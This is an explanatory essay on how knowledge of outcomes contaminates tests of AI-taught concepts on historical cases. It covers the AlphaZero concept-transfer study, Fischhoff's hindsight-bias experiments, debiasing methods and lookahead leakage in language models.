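# Hindsight contamination when AI-taught concepts are tested on historical cases

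## How testing an AI-taught concept on past cases is supposed to work

A backtest, a term borrowed from finance, is a test of prediction on past cases whose outcomes are already on record. A person or machine forecasts each outcome as if it had not yet happened. Leakage is any path by which knowledge of the outcome gets into the prediction. If there is leakage, the test suffers from hindsight contamination, and its score no longer measures foresight.

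An AI-taught concept is a new idea or distinction that a person learns from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and can then use to judge strategy or policy. Some of these concepts may be valuable, but others will be empty, and fluent wording makes it hard to tell which are which. The obvious test is whether people who have learned a concept get better at predicting how past crises, negotiations or reforms turned out.

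The AI system supplies a concept, and a person studies it, usually through examples. The testers hold out some past cases that play no part in forming or teaching the concept. The person predicts how each held-out case ended, and the testers compare those predictions with how well the same person predicted before the lesson, or with how well other people predict without it.

A better score suggests that the concept is real and that the person has understood it, two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The concept is real if applying it consistently improves predictions about cases that played no part in forming it, and the person has understood it if they apply it to new cases as the teacher would. Someone can sort every birth date under the right astrological sign and still predict nothing, while someone else can misapply a sound rule about bank runs. If scores stay flat, testers can't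 tell whether the problem is the concept or the person's understanding of it. If scores rise, that supports both conclusions only if nothing else raised them.

### The AlphaZero study

The cleanest model of such a test comes from chess. In October 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues described in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* how they had extracted new concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, March 2025), gives the fullest account, including the number of puzzles each player solved.

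They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and look for it inside the program. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who stands better, with a search that plays out possible continuations. For every position the network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, set it against inferior continuations from the same search, and looked for a vector v, a list with one weight per activation, that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

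minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves along the preferred line and the inferior one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small drives most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The procedure produces a direction in the network's internal space, with no name or description. A reader can tell what it represents only from its prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold.

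Many vectors found this way represent ideas that players already have, or apply to only one position. To steer the search towards advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The two versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength. The researchers then put the candidate vectors through two filters.

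The first was teachability. For each concept the researchers looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero saved during training that chose the same move as the finished program on fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. Selecting students at this stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. For comparison, they trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, with the program's moves as the answers, and those students improved much less.

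The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept vector from two sets of building blocks, one derived from AlphaZero's games and one from human games, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's set always rebuilt more accurately. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so fewer than two candidates in a hundred survived both filters. "Novel" here means only that recorded human games, as represented by AlphaZero's network, contain less of the pattern. Some players may still have had the idea.

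Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then took the test. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. In Phase 1, they solved four puzzles per concept to set a baseline. In Phase 2, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's continuations. In Phase 3, they solved four new puzzles per concept. Puzzles were randomly assigned to phases. The study reports a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, which fits the design if the Phase 1 puzzles are counted again in Phase 2. In that case, each player saw 24 or 32 different positions. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts to them in words.

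| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Published change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

(The published table prints the last player's second score as 7 of 15, but only 7 of 16 agrees with the stated change.)

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 after them. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. One of the concepts for which scores rose involves a quiet bishop move that provokes Black into advancing a pawn. The advance looks harmless, but it weakens the king's shelter enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better. A grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after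 it, and called one of the moves in the plan "not natural".

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the study a proof of concept because the sample is so small. The standard error looks too low. Scores rose eight times, stayed the same three times and fell twice, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. By the ordinary formula, those results cannot give a standard error much under 0.3. The average gain would still be clearly above zero, but by a smaller margin. The individual results are also fragile, since the fourth player's score changed by only one puzzle.

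The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. The researchers raise the possibility that Phase 2 primed the players to look for strange, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. They answer that players at this level already look for non-obvious ideas all the time, so prompting would help them less. That is plausible, but a second group could have tested it by studying random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time and then taking the same Phase 3. The student networks did have such a comparison. Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions, so some of what prototypes teach seems to be general.

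A player solved a puzzle by finding AlphaZero's move. This is a fair standard in chess because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, so matching its move can count as a better decision. The evidence that the concepts were real therefore came mostly from AlphaZero and its students, before any grandmaster was tested. The grandmasters' results provided evidence about whether people could understand the concepts.

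### Later work on each half of the test

People may be unable to learn a concept that one network can teach another. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) encountered this problem in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* with much simpler concepts, such as rectangles and categories of animals. When they trained a teacher network and a student network together, the two could settle on a private code in which, for example, a picture of a giraffe meant "dog". Training the student first on ordinary examples, and then training the teacher to teach that student, produced lessons closer to those a human teacher would choose. They used experiments on people as one of their two measures of success. The filter in the AlphaZero study may have a milder version of the same problem, because its students were earlier versions of the teacher.

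More recent work shows how to test whether a concept is real without a human learner. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why one chess move was better than another by naming a motif, a feature that is either present in a position or absent. The models were given four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from the worse one, and wrote each motif as a short computer program that could be applied mechanically. Press and Golubev then ran the motif on 24 unseen positions: eight from the better move, eight from the worse, and eight "nearby negatives", in which play started along the good line but a later mistake lost the advantage. The motif's score was its lowest accuracy across these three groups.

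Most of the motifs failed. When asked for general concepts, Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 6.2 per cent. One of Fable 5's motifs checked only whether the two queens stood on particular squares. It fitted every example the model had seen, but it also fitted every nearby negative, so it scored zero. An explanation can therefore read well and fit all the cases the model has seen, yet fail on new ones. The averages rose to 29.6 and 20.5 per cent with a method that first tests candidate motifs on 200,000 other positions.

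Press and Golubev also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, who preferred those from the improved method in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices. The 95 per cent interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9, which includes an even split. Nobody tested whether the players learned anything from the explanations.

The nearby negatives guard against motifs that only describe the setting in which a concept appears. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports a related weakness in probes, small classifiers used to detect human chess concepts in a chess-playing network's activations. Probes trained on standard chess lost accuracy on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so their success on familiar-looking positions had overstated how well they would recognize the same concepts elsewhere.

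Go provides a different kind of evidence, about people over decades. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension, or how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension peaked in 2016–2019, after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional, and then settled above the level of earlier decades. This design can't fully support the claim in the title. The rise began after 2008, years before AlphaGo, at about the time an earlier generation of Go programs appeared. Also, no one taught these players an identified concept or tested them on held-out positions, so the record shows that play changed but not what, if anything, the players had understood.

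In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for long conversations in which a language model keeps track of what its user knows and uses this to help the user understand the model. To find out whether the user has learned one of the machine's concepts, they suggest testing the user's predictions on new examples. They treat the concept as a function f that assigns a value c to any input x, or to an input together with an output y. The user guesses the value for a new example, and the testers compare this guess, ĉ, with the machine's value, c = f(x, y). After lessons on "superhuman chess concept 23", for instance, the learner would predict the concept's value for an unfamiliar board. When nobody can query the machine for c, Kim and colleagues fall back on results in the task itself, such as whether the player's Elo rating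 goes up.

This tests only whether the learner understands the concept, so a learner could pass even if the concept came from astrology and predicted nothing. The test is useful because testers don't need to know how a case ended. If a language model teaches a concept about political leaders, they can ask the model how it would classify a new case and see whether the learner agrees. Testers have to measure separately, against outcomes, whether the classification predicts anything. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the learner's replies shape the lesson, which is a practical difficulty because two people who have supposedly learned the same concept may have had quite different conversations about it.

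### From chess to history

In an invented example, an AI system teaches a learner that "a leader backs down when given a way to claim success at home". She practises on a few crises and then receives a case file, a written description of a past case, on the Cuban missile crisis. Her as-of date, after which she may use no information, is 27 October 1962. The Soviet Union has put nuclear missiles in Cuba, the US Navy is blocking further weapons shipments to the island, and President Kennedy has just offered a pledge not to invade if the missiles are removed. She has to predict whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, will withdraw them. The pledge would let him tell his colleagues in Moscow that he had saved Cuba, so she applies the concept and puts the probability of withdrawal at 0.9. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next day.

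The usual way to grade a forecast like hers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better:

- She says 0.9 and Khrushchev withdraws: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- She says 0.9 and he does not: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which gives a rough baseline to beat. Testers average the scores over many cases because a lucky guess can score very well on any one of them.

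Her score of 0.01 is close to perfect, but it is almost no evidence that the concept helped her, because she already knew how the crisis ended, as nearly everyone does. Someone who had never heard of the concept could have given a probability of 0.95 and scored better. The grandmasters, by contrast, faced puzzles in Phase 3 that they had not seen, and the answers were in the program.

Chess has other advantages over strategy and policy. A strong engine can identify the right move, or something close to it, and can play out the alternative to show what would have gone wrong. Historical events can't be replayed, so there is no October 1962 in which everything was the same except that Kennedy offered no pledge, which would be the counterpart of a nearby negative. The actual outcome has to serve as the answer key, but it is a poor one because a bad outcome can follow a sound judgment, and vice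 versa. Khrushchev might also have withdrawn without the pledge, for reasons that had nothing to do with his standing at home.

Testing on many cases would help with this, because luck tends to average out. Press and Golubev could use 200,000 positions to sort good motifs from bad, but a student of nuclear crises has only a small set of cases and can't make more. The best-documented cases are also the ones whose endings people know.

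Knowledge of the outcome can affect the missile crisis test in four ways. The learner may remember how the crisis ended, and even if she honestly tries to set that knowledge aside, she can still be influenced by hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a known outcome more foreseeable than it was. If the model helps her apply the concept, it may draw on accounts of October 1962 in its training data. The concept may itself summarise how famous cases ended, and fit Cuba so closely that it could hardly fail there. The case file's author, writing years later, may also have chosen details that reveal the ending.

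## What knowing the outcome does to the human learner

The learner in the Cuban example may sincerely try to answer as she would have on 27 October 1962. Psychologists have studied for fifty years whether people can do this. On average, people do it imperfectly, and they rarely notice how much knowing the outcome has changed their answers.

### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on the plains.

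One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that gave the ending, and each group got a different ending. Everyone then estimated the probability of all four endings in the light of the passage. These are the averages for the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group:

| Ending | Average probability from students given no ending (%) | Average probability from students told that this ending happened (%) |
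|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 | 57.2 |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 | 38.4 |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 | 48.0 |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 | 27.0 |

The British won, but students who were told a false ending also rated that ending as more likely, so the effect can't come from recognising the truth. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, including a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, students gave the reported ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The relative increase was largest for unlikely endings.

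Students' beliefs about the ending also changed how relevant they found the evidence. Fischhoff asked them to rate the relevance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among students who believed that the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. This is a problem for a test of strategic concepts, because much of the skill in applying a concept is deciding which facts of a case matter.

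Assigning a higher probability after the event isn't necessarily a mistake. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, replacing each ball, and then draws another blue. Before the fifth draw, the probability of blue was one half. Afterwards, a higher estimate is reasonable. If every mix was equally likely at the start, the estimate rises to 4/7. Similarly, someone who hears that the Gurkhas won may have learned something about mountain warfare.

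Fischhoff's second experiment avoids this objection by using a question with a checkable answer. He gave 80 new students the passages with endings and told them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. The right answer was what the uninformed students had said. The new students rated the reported ending too high in 13 of 16 comparisons. Their average excess was 9.2 points, slightly less than the earlier 10.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

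The exception was the passage on the Gurkha war, which was the most like a case in a strategy test. Students who tried to ignore its ending came within about a point of the uninformed group, averaged over the four endings. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, and his third experiment supports that explanation. In it, 94 students guessed how other students, who had not heard the ending, had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher on average than those who didn't, and this time the gap on the Gurkha passage was about the same size.

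Economists later gave the name "curse of knowledge" to this difficulty in judging what less informed people think. It affects the learner when she tries to imagine how the crisis looked to Kennedy's advisers. It can also affect the testers, who know how every case ended and so may choose a case as a fair test of foresight when nobody could have predicted its outcome on the as-of date.

### Remembering one's own predictions

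The students in the experiments above had to imagine not knowing an outcome they had known from the start. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also studied people who had estimated the chances of events before the outcome was known. In 1972, before President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of 15 possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which events they believed had happened.

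Among students whose errors leaned one way, about three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share rose from 67 per cent after two weeks to 84 per cent after three to six months. For events that had not happened, only 57 per cent remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to an even split to mean much.

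The lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the median answers show the size of the distortion most clearly. According to them, a student who had given an event a 30 per cent chance would typically remember giving it about 65 per cent if it seemed to have happened, and about 26 per cent if it did not. These figures are rough. Only 53 per cent of the students who made predictions were in class for the second questionnaire, and some of the rest answered by post.

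The students also forgot surprises. As far as they knew, ten per cent of the events they had given no chance did happen, yet they later remembered almost no low-probability events coming true. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which describes the study for intelligence analysts, adds that analysts also rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow, or rarely show it.

If a tester teaches a concept and then asks the learner what she would have said before the lesson, her answer will lean towards the outcome she now knows. She will credit her earlier self with too much foresight, so the lesson will appear to have added less than it did. The AlphaZero study avoided this problem by measuring a baseline before the lessons.

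### How large and how reliable the effect is

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more probable. They call this correlation small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found a standardised difference, d, of 0.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.36 to 0.42. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it. The two results agree fairly well, since a correlation of 0.17 converts to a d of about 0.35.

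Both pairs of numbers include many studies that used almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the length of a river. These questions produce larger effects than real events or case histories do, so the effect for historical cases is probably below the average. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also estimated the share of people whose decisions the bias would change. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 27 per cent, depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

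Direct replications of Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replication studies, lists three attempts. Chen and colleagues repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a d of 0.60, well above the pooled figure. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran a preregistered version of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Their combined comparisons gave a d of only 0.12, though the interval printed around it, 0.07 to 0.37, is so lopsided that it may be a misprint. The third attempt, from 2024, also failed, but its result is reported in nearly the same words as the Brazilian study's, so the two may be one project.

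The average effect is well established, but its size in any particular group is hard to predict, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a standard ten points from every answer.

Even a moderate shift towards the known outcome makes a large difference to a Brier score. Suppose a learner would forecast 0.5 without knowing the outcome, which scores 0.25. If she knows the outcome and tries to ignore it, but still drifts 9.2 percentage points towards it, as Fischhoff's students did on average, she forecasts 0.592 and scores 0.17, an improvement large enough to be a good result for a concept under test.

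If her answers drifted toward the known outcome equally before and after the lesson, much of the error would cancel when the testers compared them. It doesn't cancel if the lesson makes that outcome more convincing. If her drift doubles after she learns the concept, she gives a probability of about 0.68 and scores 0.10, so the lesson seems to have improved her foresight even if the concept is worthless.

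### The story a concept supplies

Psychologists usually divide hindsight bias into three parts. The first is the distorted memory that the Nixon study measured, the second is the feeling that the event was bound to happen (inevitability), and the third is the feeling that one could have predicted it (foreseeability). People can have one without the others. For example, an engineer who finds a hidden crack in a collapsed bridge may decide that the collapse was inevitable but that nobody could have foreseen it.

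A new concept may make an outcome seem both more inevitable and more foreseeable, because it offers a causal explanation. Before the lesson, the learner knew that Khrushchev withdrew but perhaps had no clear idea why. Once the concept gives her a reason, the withdrawal starts to look like the natural result of Kennedy's pledge. Since the pledge was public knowledge on 27 October, it also seems that anyone with the concept could have seen the withdrawal coming.

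Meanwhile, the learner gives less weight to other facts from the same day. A Soviet missile crew in Cuba had shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Moscow had added a demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. A reader who didn't know the ending might have taken either as a sign that the crisis was getting worse. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw, the learner could have used the same concept to explain his refusal, by saying that a promise from Washington was too flimsy to present as a victory.

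This fits Fischhoff's explanation of his results. He suggested that as soon as people hear an outcome, they merge it with everything else they know about the event and reinterpret the other facts until everything makes sense together. This happens without effort, so they don't notice it and can't easily undo it. A concept that makes sense of a case would aid this process.

There is less experimental evidence on explanations than on outcomes, and it is mixed. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reviews several earlier studies. In 1995 Wong gave people descriptions of 12 studies of teaching methods, with either the real result or its opposite, and added an explanation for some readers. Results seemed more obvious when they came with an explanation. Maguire and colleagues found in 2011 that people were less surprised by an event when they were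 given a plausible reason for it than when they had to think of one themselves. In one example, someone overslept on the day of an important meeting, and the reason given was that a power cut had stopped the alarm. This comparison is closely relevant to AI-taught concepts, because the learner is given the explanation instead of having to think of it.

People can also keep believing an explanation after the evidence for it is discredited. In a 1980 study by Anderson and colleagues, people explained data suggesting that risk-taking made firefighters either better or worse at their jobs. They still believed the conclusion after the researchers told them that the data were fake. If a learner has used a concept to explain Cuba, telling her later that the concept failed a proper test may not fully remove its influence.

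Munnich and colleagues found much less in their own experiments. They described four psychological studies to 112 online workers and then to 166 students. Some read no results, some read the results, and some also read an explanation. Participants then rated how surprising each result was and how likely it was to recur if someone repeated the study. Neither the results nor the explanations had a consistent effect. In the student experiment, those who had read an explanation were, if anything, slightly more surprised than those who had read no results.

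The design may explain this. Before giving their ratings, all the participants had to explain how the study could have come out differently, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that this may have removed the bias. The participants who read no results had also written an explanation of the actual result, without knowing that it was real. So the experiment doesn't really compare people who have a causal story with people who don't.

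In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate experiments that come closer to the effect of learning a concept. In the original experiments, Groß and colleagues had found that people misremember their earlier estimates even when they learn the answers only to other items of the same kind. The same people also got better at estimating new items, so hindsight bias can accompany real learning. If concepts work in the same way, a learner might misremember her earlier view of Cuba after practising only on Berlin and Suez, and this would not show that the concept was empty.

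No published experiment seems to have measured hindsight bias in people who had been taught a concept from an AI system. The claim that such a concept worsens this bias is inferred from Wong's result and Fischhoff's account of how people absorb an outcome. It is plausible, but the null results of Munnich and colleagues are a reason not to treat it as settled.

### Judging a decision by its result

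Some tests ask the learner to judge a decision instead of predicting an event. She might have to say whether Kennedy was right to offer the pledge. Such judgments are prone to a different error, called outcome bias, which is the tendency to rate the same decision more highly when it turned out well than when it turned out badly.

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge medical decisions partly by their outcomes. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the decision higher when the man lived than when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. This first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and showed each person only one version,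 so that nobody could compare the two. They also found that the outcome affected the ratings.

Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias. The case gives the risk of death as 8 per cent, and a reader can accept that figure but still blame the physician because the patient died. Similarly, the learner might correctly judge that in October 1962 the pledge had only an even chance of working, but still call it wise because it worked.

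Knowing the outcome can make a learner's ratings unreliable as evidence. If she says that the concept helped her recognise Kennedy's good judgment in the Cuban Missile Crisis, she may only be reporting that the crisis ended peacefully. She may also find the concept useful because it agrees with a known success, whether or not it would have helped anyone choose beforehand.

### Warnings, alternatives and written records

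Warning people about hindsight bias and asking them to resist it is the simplest remedy, but it does little. In Fischhoff's second experiment, telling people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome reduced the average shift by less than two points. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than other studies. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff again concludes that warnings have little effect, and thinks that changing how people reason about past events is more promising. It is therefore worth putting "imagine it is 27 October 1962" at the top of the Cuba case file, but the testers shouldn't rely on it.

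A better-supported approach is to ask people how things could have turned out otherwise. Slovic and Fischhoff tried this in 1977 with the results of scientific studies, and hindsight bias became weaker but did not disappear. The number of alternatives turns out to matter, and more can be worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), returned to the Gurkha war with 79 American students. They told most of them who had won, asked some to list ways in which the other side could have won, and then asked how probable the real winner's victory would have seemed without that knowledge:

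| What the students did | Average probability for the winner (%) |
|---|---|
| Heard no ending | 48 |
| Heard the ending, listed no alternatives | 58 |
| Heard the ending, were asked for two alternatives | 54 |
| Heard the ending, were asked for ten alternatives | 68 |

The students who heard no ending rated one side or the other, and "the winner" in the other groups was whichever side the researchers had named. Students asked for ten alternatives found the task hard and came up with about nine. They seem to have concluded from the difficulty that the war could have gone differently in only a few ways. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz found the same pattern when they asked for 12 alternatives in studies of a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. The bias did not grow when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

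Sanna and colleagues show clearly that listing many alternatives does harm, but their evidence that a short list helps is weaker. The students who listed two alternatives didn't differ reliably from those who listed none, or from those who had heard no ending, so the table doesn't establish that two is the right number.

In the Cuban case, the testers might ask the learner for two ways the missiles could have stayed. She can probably think of two: Khrushchev might have held out for an open deal on Turkey, or an American air strike might have come before his reply. If they ask for ten, she will run short, especially if she searches only with the new concept, which draws her attention to what Khrushchev could claim at home. Testers could tell her in advance that a short list may only reflect how little she knows about Soviet politics in 1962. This suggestion follows from the study of football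 and the election, but nobody has tried it with a learner of this kind.

The last remedy is to write predictions down before the outcome is known, keep the record, and look at it afterwards. Making a prediction isn't enough on its own. The Nixon study is sometimes taken as evidence that it is, but the students had all written down their figures and still misremembered them. Another group, who had made no predictions and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed much the same bias.

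The learner has known since school how the Cuban missile crisis ended, so any judgment she records now is already affected by the outcome. The estimates she wrote down before the lesson still stop her from misremembering how she judged the case without the concept, but they can't show how she would have judged it in 1962.

Records are more useful in practice sessions, where the learner predicts, hears the result and tries to improve. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a person without a record who gives an event a 30 per cent chance and, after it happens, remembers having said 50. She decides to prepare better for 50 per cent events, and so learns nothing about the 30 per cent events that will keep surprising her. If she could see her original figure, she would learn that 30 per cent events happen fairly often.

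It is less clear that seeing the past as predictable makes people overconfident about their next prediction. Psychologists have long assumed that it does, but Silverstein (2025), who set out to test the assumption in the dissertation *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no earlier evidence for it.

### Cases the learner has never heard of

Autocast is a collection of forecasting-tournament questions for training and testing language models. The 2022 paper that introduced it, "Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks", says that people can't be trained on past cases because they already know the outcomes. This is plainly true of Cuba. It is also fairly true of recent news, which most tournament questions are about and which keen forecasters tend to follow.

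A past event can test a person's judgement as well as a future one if the person really doesn't know how it ended. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the students who heard no ending were judging a war more than 150 years old, and they spread their probabilities widely over all four possible outcomes. Fischhoff wondered whether such people might behave differently because they knew the event was already over. He reports five further experiments in which placing the possible outcomes in the past or the future made no difference to how likely people thought they were. Forecasters can therefore practise on resolved questions they haven't come across.

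So the testers could replace Cuba with a border dispute that the learner has never read about. She would have no memory of the ending to suppress, and hindsight bias could not affect her judgment until she heard the result. Choosing an unfamiliar case reduces the learner's hindsight bias more than any of the instructions that Fischhoff or Sanna tried.

It is hard to make sure that a case is unfamiliar to the learner. Asking "do you know how this ended?" reveals only what she can consciously recall. She may not recognise the war of 1814 and still know that Britain went on to rule India for more than a century, which makes a crushing British defeat seem unlikely. A learner with a good general education will have scraps of knowledge like this about most large conflicts. After each prediction, testers could ask her whether she recognised the case and what she knew of the country's later history,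 but they would have to ask before revealing the result, because hindsight would otherwise affect that answer too.

Obscure cases also change what the test covers. A concept about leaders who need to claim success at home may work best in highly public crises, where a leader has an audience to satisfy, and those are the crises people remember. A forgotten border dispute may have had no such audience, so a concept that fails there could still be right about the Cuban missile crisis. Each unfamiliar case also works only once per learner, because after she hears how it ended, she has the same hindsight that people already have about Cuba.

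## What the model remembers and whether it can be told to ignore it

A language model may have been trained on accounts of a border dispute that the learner has never heard of. During training, the model predicts the next word across a large collection of text, and each prediction adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. The text includes news reports, encyclopedias, memoirs and histories, many of them written after the events they describe. The model can therefore learn how the dispute ended even if the testers' question and case file have never been published. A developer who searches the training data for the question and finds nothing still can't rule out that the model has learned the answer.

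Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, showed that a model's knowledge of later events can leak into its predictions about the past. They gave a model transcripts of companies' earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each company would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist at the time of the calls, appeared in 6.8 per cent of the answers. They also asked a model to predict the winners of very close elections to the US House of Representatives from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time, although researchers usually treat the outcomes of such elections as near coin tosses. Telling the model not to use later information did not eliminate the leakage. These tests can prove that leakage occurred, but they can't rule it out, because a model may use what it remembers without writing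 anything that obviously dates from later.

### Teacher, assistant and grader

When a concept is tested, an AI system can serve as the learner's teacher, assistant or grader, and what it remembers can distort the result in any of these roles.

A model used as a teacher chooses hints and worked examples. Suppose a learner practises on the Suez crisis of 1956, and the model's hint directs her to American pressure on the pound. Historians later gave that pressure much of the credit for making Britain stop its invasion, but before the outcome it was one worrying fact among many. The learner will do well on the exercise partly because the hint pointed her to the fact that turned out to matter.

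The nearest evidence on this role comes from *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could write material using only what was known before a given date. Leakage rates ranged from 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and the prompt, when the models listed facts about a Wikipedia topic, and from 39 to 86 per cent when they listed notable computer science papers. (The paper defines this second rate in two ways, but the numbers fit the share of lists with at least one paper published after the cutoff.) The models date from 2024 and were not asked to teach, but picking a notable paper is much like picking an instructive example, and hindsight makes both easier.

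A learner with an AI assistant can consult it during the test. She might ask whether Khrushchev has a way to claim success, or what probability the model would give. The model's memory of October 1962 then influences her forecast, and a learner who copied its number would appear to have mastered the concept. Testers can prevent this by removing the model before the test, but that doesn't undo the effect of hints she has already had.

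A grader marks the learner's reasoning or supplies the right classification of a case. Kim and colleagues' test of understanding uses the machine as a grader, since it checks whether the learner classifies new cases as the machine does. A model trained on histories of the missile crisis may classify Kennedy's pledge as "a way to claim success at home" partly because those histories record that Khrushchev withdrew. If the learner, who also knows that he withdrew, agrees with the model, their agreement may show only that both had information about the outcome. The experiments described below tested models as forecasters and writers, so the size of this effect in a grader is unknown.

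### Simulated ignorance

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if today were the as-of date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and tests whether it produces the same forecasts as true ignorance, where the model has never seen the outcome.

They used nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model has a training cutoff, the date when its training data end, according to its developer. The cutoffs ranged from April 2024 to January 2025. Of the questions, 201 were settled before the earliest cutoff, so every model could have read the answers in training. The other 276 were settled after the latest cutoff, so none of the models could have. The researchers told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023, which was before any of the questions was settled, and compared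 Brier scores on the two sets. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the scores should have been about the same.

Human forecasters provided a check on difficulty. Li and colleagues took only the forecasts that people had made in the first two weeks after each question opened:

| Questions | Average Brier score, people | Average Brier score, models |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before every model's cutoff | 0.232 | 0.11 |
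| Settled after every model's cutoff | 0.243 | 0.24 |

People found the later questions only slightly harder. The models did about as well as people on the later questions and far better on the earlier ones. The published table presents the models' scores as results with the instruction, but they seem to come from runs without it, because the paper reports a gap much smaller than 0.13 when the instruction is used.

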